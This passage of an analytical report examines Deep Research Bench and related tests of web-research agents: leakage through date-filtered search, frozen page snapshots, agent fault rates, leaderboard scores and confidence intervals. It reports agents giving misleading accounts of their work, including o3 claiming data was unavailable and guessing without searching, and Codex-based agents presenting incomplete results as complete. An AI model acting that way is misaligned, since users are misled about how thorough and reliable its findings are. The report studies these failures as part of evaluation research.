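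The experiment used 93 questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page that revealed the answer. With only the pages free of later information, the model scored 0.242, about the same as its 0.244 without any pages. With the pages that contained strong clues or the answer, its score improved to 0.108. Someone who trusted the date filter could have mistaken the effect of these leaks for a big improvement in forecasting.

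The effect on an ordinary set of questions would be smaller, because El Lahib and colleagues chose these 93 for their leaks. An agent that opened only ten pages might also miss the one page in a hundred that revealed the answer. The same model judged the pages and made the forecasts, so it could have misread a page in the same way both times. But its judgments about which pages revealed the answer agreed well with those of human readers.

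RetroSearch closes the four routes as long as the stored copy is older than the event. An article saved in May cannot have a sidebar about something that happened in December. The order of Google's results can still hint at the outcome, as El Lahib and colleagues also point out, but such a hint reveals much less than a page that states the outcome. They recommend frozen snapshots as one remedy, though they did not test any.

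### Collections with their own search engine

Researchers can remove the ranking leak completely by searching a fixed collection with their own index. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) does this with 100,195 documents for 830 questions from BrowseComp, an OpenAI test of finding obscure facts. The team gave the o3 model each question and its answer and had it look for supporting pages. Student annotators spent more than 400 hours checking those pages and filling gaps. The team then added distracting pages from Google searches on parts of each question. Anyone can repeat the test exactly, and *CORE* (2026) was still using it in November 2026.

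The choice of search engine strongly affects BrowseComp-Plus scores. o3 answered 49% of the questions correctly with BM25, a standard method that matches words, and 63% with a newer method that matches by meaning. That 14-point difference is about twice the gap between o3 and GPT-5 when both used the same search method. A BrowseComp-Plus score therefore describes an agent with a particular search engine, which may be quite unlike Google. The result is also a reason to question Bosse and colleagues' assumption that changes in Google's ranking have little effect on RetroSearch scores, although Google is unlikely to change as much in a year as these two methods differ.

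A small collection built around a test's questions may also be easier to search than the web. *CMASS* (2026) uses 553 million documents that other researchers assembled to train language models. It is then harder to find questions that the collection can answer. *CORE* describes a test that adapts BrowseComp-Plus questions to this collection and checks that the documents support every step. The released version has 57 questions, compared with 830 in BrowseComp-Plus.

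*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed collection of 7.36 million news articles from 141 sources for forecasting. New articles appear as the agent moves through the simulated days. The researchers chose to use their own search index after finding faults in the date filtering of outside search services.

Some kinds of research need more than news. Wang and colleagues compared agents that searched only an archive, mostly of news, with agents that also had live web pages screened for later information. The archive alone produced about four-fifths of the improvement in forecasts. It fell short in technology, health and culture, where Wang and colleagues suggest the decisive sources are often the websites of companies, regulators and industry groups. Deep Research Bench depends heavily on such sources. Its sample tasks involve finding medical device recalls, datacenters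 and the origins of claims, and a news archive would lack many of the necessary pages. Searching through Google is therefore a reasonable choice for this kind of test, despite the leak.

### Pastcasting, where leaks matter most

A leak that helps an agent in Deep Research Bench makes it easier to find an answer the agent was supposed to find anyway, but in pastcasting the agent must not find the answer at all. FutureSearch nevertheless uses RetroSearch for both. In its Bench to the Future series, each forecasting question comes with thousands of pages stored before the outcome was known, and FutureSearch's own servers enforce a separate cutoff date for each question, whatever the agent requests.

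Wildman and colleagues found that the first edition gave results comparable to forecasts made on the live web before the outcomes were known. The second edition has about 10,100 stored pages per question. When it released its data, FutureSearch wrote that collecting the pages ahead of time guaranteed "no leakage of the future". The guarantee holds for the text of the pages, but their order in search results can still reflect later events. For example, if a question asks whether a bill will pass and it later does, Google may rank old articles about the bill higher.

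The third edition's questions date from late April or May 2026. The training data of one model, Claude Opus 5, also runs to May 2026, so FutureSearch checked for signs that the data included any outcomes. It asked the model about five events from that May, such as the winners of the Kentucky Derby and Eurovision, and the model got none right. The model's lead over others was no larger on questions that resolved soon after its training ended. It also made fewer near-certain forecasts than most other models. In its biggest wins, every source that mattered was older than the question's date.

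These checks make it unlikely that Claude Opus 5 had memorized many outcomes. The five quiz questions are weak evidence by themselves, because a model that had memorized a third of such events would still miss all five about 13% of the time. The timing of its lead is more convincing, since it draws on all the questions. FutureSearch concedes that a model with more recent training may research better because its training data includes recent news, even if it has memorized none of the outcomes.

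FutureSearch checked the dates of the sources and a sample of the model's search queries, but did not directly measure whether later events had moved those sources up the search results. Any such ranking leak would be available to every model, so comparing models might not reveal it. It could make all the forecasters look better than they would have been at the time without changing their order much.

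## What agents scored and how they failed

In May 2025 an agent running on OpenAI's o3 led the live runs with 0.51, and GPT-4 Turbo, a model from a year earlier, scored 0.27. From these two scores and the noise ceiling of 0.8, FutureSearch estimated that AI had closed 45% of the gap to a skilled researcher. The estimate assumes that a gain of 0.1 means as much near the top of the scale as near the bottom, and that GPT-4 Turbo was representative of the best agents of April 2024. If another model of that time would have done better, the gap has closed by less. After reading many of the agents' runs, Bosse and colleagues thought that 45% slightly exaggerated the progress.

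The best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI finished close together, although o3 had a clear lead at the time on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. FutureSearch suspects that the exam depends more on stored knowledge and deduction, while web research depends more on planning and thoroughness. Runs took one to ten minutes, and longer runs did not generally score higher.

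### Eleven commercial products

Bosse and colleagues also gave the tasks to eleven products, including OpenAI's Deep Research, Gemini Deep Research and Perplexity. People typed the prompts by hand, once per task. The products could not connect to RetroSearch, so they used the live web. This ruled out tasks where FutureSearch has to block a page containing the answer, leaving 66 of the 89 tasks.

ChatGPT with o3 and web search did best, beating even OpenAI's Deep Research, which also ran on o3 and had extra training for this kind of work. ChatGPT with o3 tended to check its answers before finishing, and it did well on every task type except Gather Evidence, where no agent scored highly. The authors conclude that the extra training helps little on tasks with a simple, fairly clear measure of success. Perplexity's standard Pro search also beat its Deep Research. But Google's Gemini Deep Research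 scored noticeably higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro with search, so the conclusion may hold only for some companies' products.

The test procedure could introduce errors. OpenAI's Deep Research always asked a clarifying question first, and the testers always replied "You decide." A second prompt asked each product to put its answer into a fixed format, and this step sometimes dropped items. One product found 19 links but included only 17 in its formatted answer. The testers corrected the mistakes they noticed. Claude's web search apparently could not read PDFs. When ChatGPT offered two answers, the testers "always picked the right one", which presumably means the one on the right of the screen. Picking the correct one would have given ChatGPT an unfair advantage.

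ChatGPT with o3 also did better than FutureSearch's own o3 agent. FutureSearch guesses that this is because OpenAI's system prompt encourages thoroughness and because OpenAI trained o3 to work with its internal search tool. The result comes from one run on 66 tasks, so FutureSearch is not confident that it would hold up.

### What went wrong in the runs

To find out why agents failed, Bosse and colleagues read through many traces, listed the common faults, and used o3 to detect them. When they asked a model to list every problem in a trace, it raised many false alarms and still missed most of the real faults. Marking a single step, giving o3 the context, and asking about one fault worked much better. This method needs a separate call for every fault at every step, so they applied it to only 16 to 32 traces for each of six models. Neither o3 nor Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the six.

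FutureSearch trusted o3's verdicts on only three faults. A hallucination is a tool call with made-up information, such as a search for a report that does not exist. A repeated call is one the agent has already made. Forgetting means the agent could have made a better call using what it had already seen, as when it searches for an article after finding the link.

| Model | Steps per run | Steps with forgetting | Steps with a repeated call | Steps with a hallucination |
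|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 10.8 | 11.1% | 23.6% | 1.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 14.4 | 17.1% | 17.5% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 10.5 | 9.0% | 19.8% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.1 | 11.5% | 4.4% | 15.9% |
| Mistral Small | 10.1 | 16.2% | 10.7% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 13.1 | 35.6% | 29.3% | 1.9% |

Multiplying the per-step rates by the number of steps in a run gives a better idea of their effect. GPT-4 Turbo forgot something 4.7 times in an average run, compared with 1.2 times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. DeepSeek-R1 hallucinated far more often per step than the others but stopped after about four steps, so it averaged less than one hallucination per run. Bosse and colleagues write that newer and better models seem to repeat themselves less. The table only weakly supports this, since Mistral Small repeated calls less than half as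 often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking but scored much lower.

Deep Research Bench then used a linear regression to predict task scores from the three faults. Forgetting had the largest negative coefficient, at −0.84 (p = 0.014), followed by hallucination at −0.65 (p = 0.055). The coefficient for repeated calls, −0.17, was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.63). Together the three faults explained 9% of the variation in the scores used to fit the model and 13% in a separate test set.

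The −0.84 for forgetting can't be read as points lost, because the regression's intercept, the predicted score for a run without any of these faults, is −2.14, and no real score can be below 0. FutureSearch must have rescaled something but does not explain what. The regression also does not show that forgetting causes failure. Agents would do badly on hard tasks anyway, and those tasks also lead to long searches, which give an agent more to forget. A better test, which FutureSearch suggests but has not run, would be to correct a faulty step, restart the agent from there and see whether its score improves.

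Most of the variation therefore has other causes. From reading the traces, Bosse and colleagues suggest that agents often stopped too early and accepted what they found too readily. On one task, o3 immediately reported that the data was not available and returned a guess without doing any research. On a task to find the best-performing example of a technology, Gemini 2.5 Pro ran a few searches, found a leaderboard and reported the top number, which was wrong. On a task that required the best number available, o3 accepted a poor-quality figure although the second result of its search was a clearly better source. The researchers estimate that mistaking a wrong answer for the right one accounted for perhaps 5–10% of failures among the best models.

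Some of the early stopping happened because the prompts hardly asked for thoroughness, but agents from late 2026 still stop early. *MExAS* (Wolfson, 2026) tested whether agents could find every relevant item in ten fixed collections of documents from fact-checking, programming, law and medicine. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, reached an F1 score of 64.4%. Agents built with OpenAI's Codex rarely acknowledged that their results might be incomplete, even when they had reviewed less than half of a collection. The collections in CogComp's *MExAS* dataset have between about 4,700 and 291,000 rows, so an agent could work out how much it had left unread. It can't do that on the open web, so users there have even less reason to assume that a list is complete because an agent presents it confidently.

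Agents also fail to check things that a request does not mention. In *BlindToChange*, Pruthi (2026) asked agents for recommendations when a recent event had ruled out the obvious choice, as a temporary closure would rule out a museum visit. Even with high reasoning effort, scores were up to 27.5 points lower than when the question asked about the event directly. In more than half of the failures, the agent had not searched directly for whether the relevant fact had changed.

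### The leaderboard of June 2026

FutureSearch's leaderboard of June 10, 2026 has 37 entries, each a model at a particular effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons. These are some of them:

| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task | Estimated runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 0.553 | $0.53 | 183 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (high) | 0.549 | $0.46 | 262 s |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (high) | 0.548 | $0.46 | 140 s |
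| GPT-5.5 (high) | 0.540 | $0.36 | 231 s |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (low) | 0.514 | $0.24 | 73 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (high) | 0.502 | $0.35 | 121 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash (low) | 0.498 | $0.10 | 96 s |
| GPT-5 (low) | 0.496 | $0.25 | 230 s |
| Claude Opus 4 (medium) | 0.468 | $1.64 | 283 s |
| o3 | 0.452 | $0.12 | 173 s |
| GPT-5.4 (low) | 0.351 | $0.14 | 139 s |

The research leaderboard still had the June date in December 2026. It doesn't include Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, although FutureSearch's forecasting leaderboard on the same page includes both. The 0.553 score is therefore out of date as a measure of what the best models can do.

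o3 scored 0.452 on the 169 tasks and had scored 0.46 on the frozen web with the original 89, so the larger set seems about as hard for it. If the ceiling is still 0.8, the rise from o3 to Opus 4.6 closed 29% of the gap that remained.

Costs vary much more than scores. Gemini 3 Flash got 90% of the top score for about a fifth of the cost. Opus 4, an older model, cost three times as much as Opus 4.6 and scored lower.

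In an analysis from before the June update, FutureSearch used the scores to pick Opus 4.6 (low) for the high effort level of its own product, because it offered most of the top score at less than half the cost. The choices for the other two levels look odd. Gemini 3 Flash (low), used for the medium level, scored 0.499 at $0.051 a task, while Gemini 3 Flash (minimal), used for the low level, scored 0.504 at twice the cost. By June, Gemini 3 Flash (low) had the higher score, 0.498 to 0.490, and both cost $0.10 a task.

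### Paying for more reasoning

Of the eight models on the leaderboard with at least two clearly ordered effort settings, six scored higher at their highest setting than at their lowest. The average gain across all eight was 0.02, and GPT-5.5 gained the most, going from 0.487 to 0.540. GPT-5 got worse, scoring 0.496 at low effort, 0.486 at medium and 0.481 at high, while its cost rose from $0.25 to $0.39 a task. Gemini 3 Flash also did slightly worse at its highest setting than at its lowest.

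Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found less benefit from extra reasoning. They made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy. They write in the abstract that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 comparisons include ties. The newest model for which they compared effort levels was Claude Opus 4.1, so later models may make better use of the extra reasoning.

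On BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed document collection, Sharifymoghaddam and Lin (2026) note that more reasoning often improves results but uses more tokens. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) describes a case in which an agent solved 16 more tasks overall at higher effort but failed some that it had solved at lower effort. Someone who runs an agent only once cannot tell whether higher effort helped or hurt.

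Extra effort may also stop helping much beyond some point. On one task in *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis in particle physics, Claude Opus 5.5 reached at most 11% of the expert reference score at low effort. It averaged 36%, 49% and 38% at medium, high and maximum effort. Three runs per setting are too few to tell those averages apart, given that the medium runs ranged from 8% to 89%.

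### Which gaps are larger than chance

FutureSearch publishes confidence intervals for its forecasting leaderboard but not for Deep Research Bench. A rough estimate is easy to make. If the scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation *s*, the standard error of an average over *n* tasks is

standard error = s ÷ √n

If every task were scored either right or wrong, the standard deviation of task scores, *s*, would be about 0.5 for an agent that averages 0.55. Partial credit probably lowers it to around 0.4. With 169 tasks, the standard error is then 0.4 ÷ √169, or about 0.03, and the 95% interval is about ±0.06.

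Comparisons between two agents are somewhat more precise because both face the same tasks, and a hard task lowers both scores. If *r* is the correlation between their scores across tasks,

standard error of the difference = s × √(2(1 − r) ÷ n)

With an assumed *r* of 0.7, this is 0.024, so a gap needs to be about 0.05 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With an *r* of 0.5, the gap needs to be 0.06. The true error is a little larger because weighting each task type equally gives more weight to types with few tasks.

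By this estimate, the leader is not clearly better than the next seven entries, the lowest of which is Sonnet 4.6 (low) at 0.504. Opus 4.8 (high), 0.051 behind the leader, is a borderline case. The 0.101 gap between Opus 4.6 and o3 is very unlikely to be chance. GPT-5 scored 0.015 lower on its high setting than on its low one, but that could easily be chance, so the extra reasoning probably wasted money rather than made the results worse.

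A model's score can also change between updates. Opus 4.6 (low) scored 0.531 in FutureSearch's earlier analysis and 0.514 in June, a drop slightly larger than its June lead over Gemini 3 Flash (low).

Under the same assumptions, with an *r* of 0.5, the true difference between o3 and GPT-4 Turbo on the 89 tasks of 2025 is between 0.16 and 0.32. The share of the gap that had closed could therefore be anywhere from about 30% to 60%, even if the ceiling of 0.8 is exactly right.

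Adding tasks is the better way to reduce this error. In *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, Kong (2026) found on two sets of search questions that spending a fixed budget on more questions gave a standard error 12.6% lower than spending it on three searches per question. Going from 89 tasks to 169 should have cut FutureSearch's standard error by about 27%.

### Why the best scores are near 0.55

Leading models do much better on some other search tests. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.931 on DeepSearchQA, while the same model scores 0.502 on FutureSearch's board. DeepSearchQA has 900 handmade tasks that require complete lists of answers from scattered sources (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), which sounds at least as hard as much of Deep Research Bench. An aggregator's figure is weaker evidence than a developer's own report, but a gap of 0.43 still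 needs explaining.

If FutureSearch's estimate is right, the noise ceiling accounts for almost half of the gap between 0.553 and a perfect score. Faulty reference answers can also blur the ranking. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) found that the scores of neighboring agents in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, differed by less than the errors in its tests. Deep Research Bench may well have the same problem near the top.

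Outdated reference answers are harder to detect. They would hurt newer models most, because those models are more likely to know of later developments, and Opus 4.8 did score lower than Opus 4.6 at all three effort levels. But they are probably not the main cause of the larger decline among OpenAI's models at low effort. Scores there fell from 0.496 for GPT-5 to 0.428 for GPT-5.1, 0.411 for GPT-5.2 and 0.351 for GPT-5.4, then rose to 0.487 for GPT-5.5, which outdated answers should have hurt even more. More likely, some of these models stop early when the prompt is plain and the effort setting is low, or do not work well in FutureSearch's agent loop.

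Pages missing from RetroSearch probably explain less of the gap. In 2025, agents scored about 0.03 lower on average in frozen runs than in live ones, and o3 scored about 0.05 lower. That difference may have grown since then, but it would have to be several times larger to explain the gap.

The agent's simple design is a more likely explanation. It has two tools and no subagents, and ChatGPT with the same o3 model appeared to do better in 2025. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents designed for a particular benchmark beat a general-purpose agent with the same model in 9 of 12 comparisons on one benchmark and 11 of 12 on another. According to a post reproduced on Backlist, FutureSearch also saw a benefit in mid-2025 from using multiple agents on Deep Research Bench tasks where what an agent finds first can mislead it. A single agent may accept a misleading result that several agents would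 disagree about and check again.

Some of the shortfall is surely real difficulty. Wolfson's result shows that a much newer model in a fuller agent still misses many items when it has to find everything. In a Gather Evidence task, the agent also has to work out what would count as evidence, whereas a typical search test states exactly what to find. If the ceiling accounts for 0.20 of the missing 0.45 and absent pages for about 0.05, then real difficulty, the simple agent and the plain prompts together account for the remaining 0.20, roughly. FutureSearch could separate these by running one model on the same 169 tasks with a better agent, and then again with prompts that ask for thoroughness.
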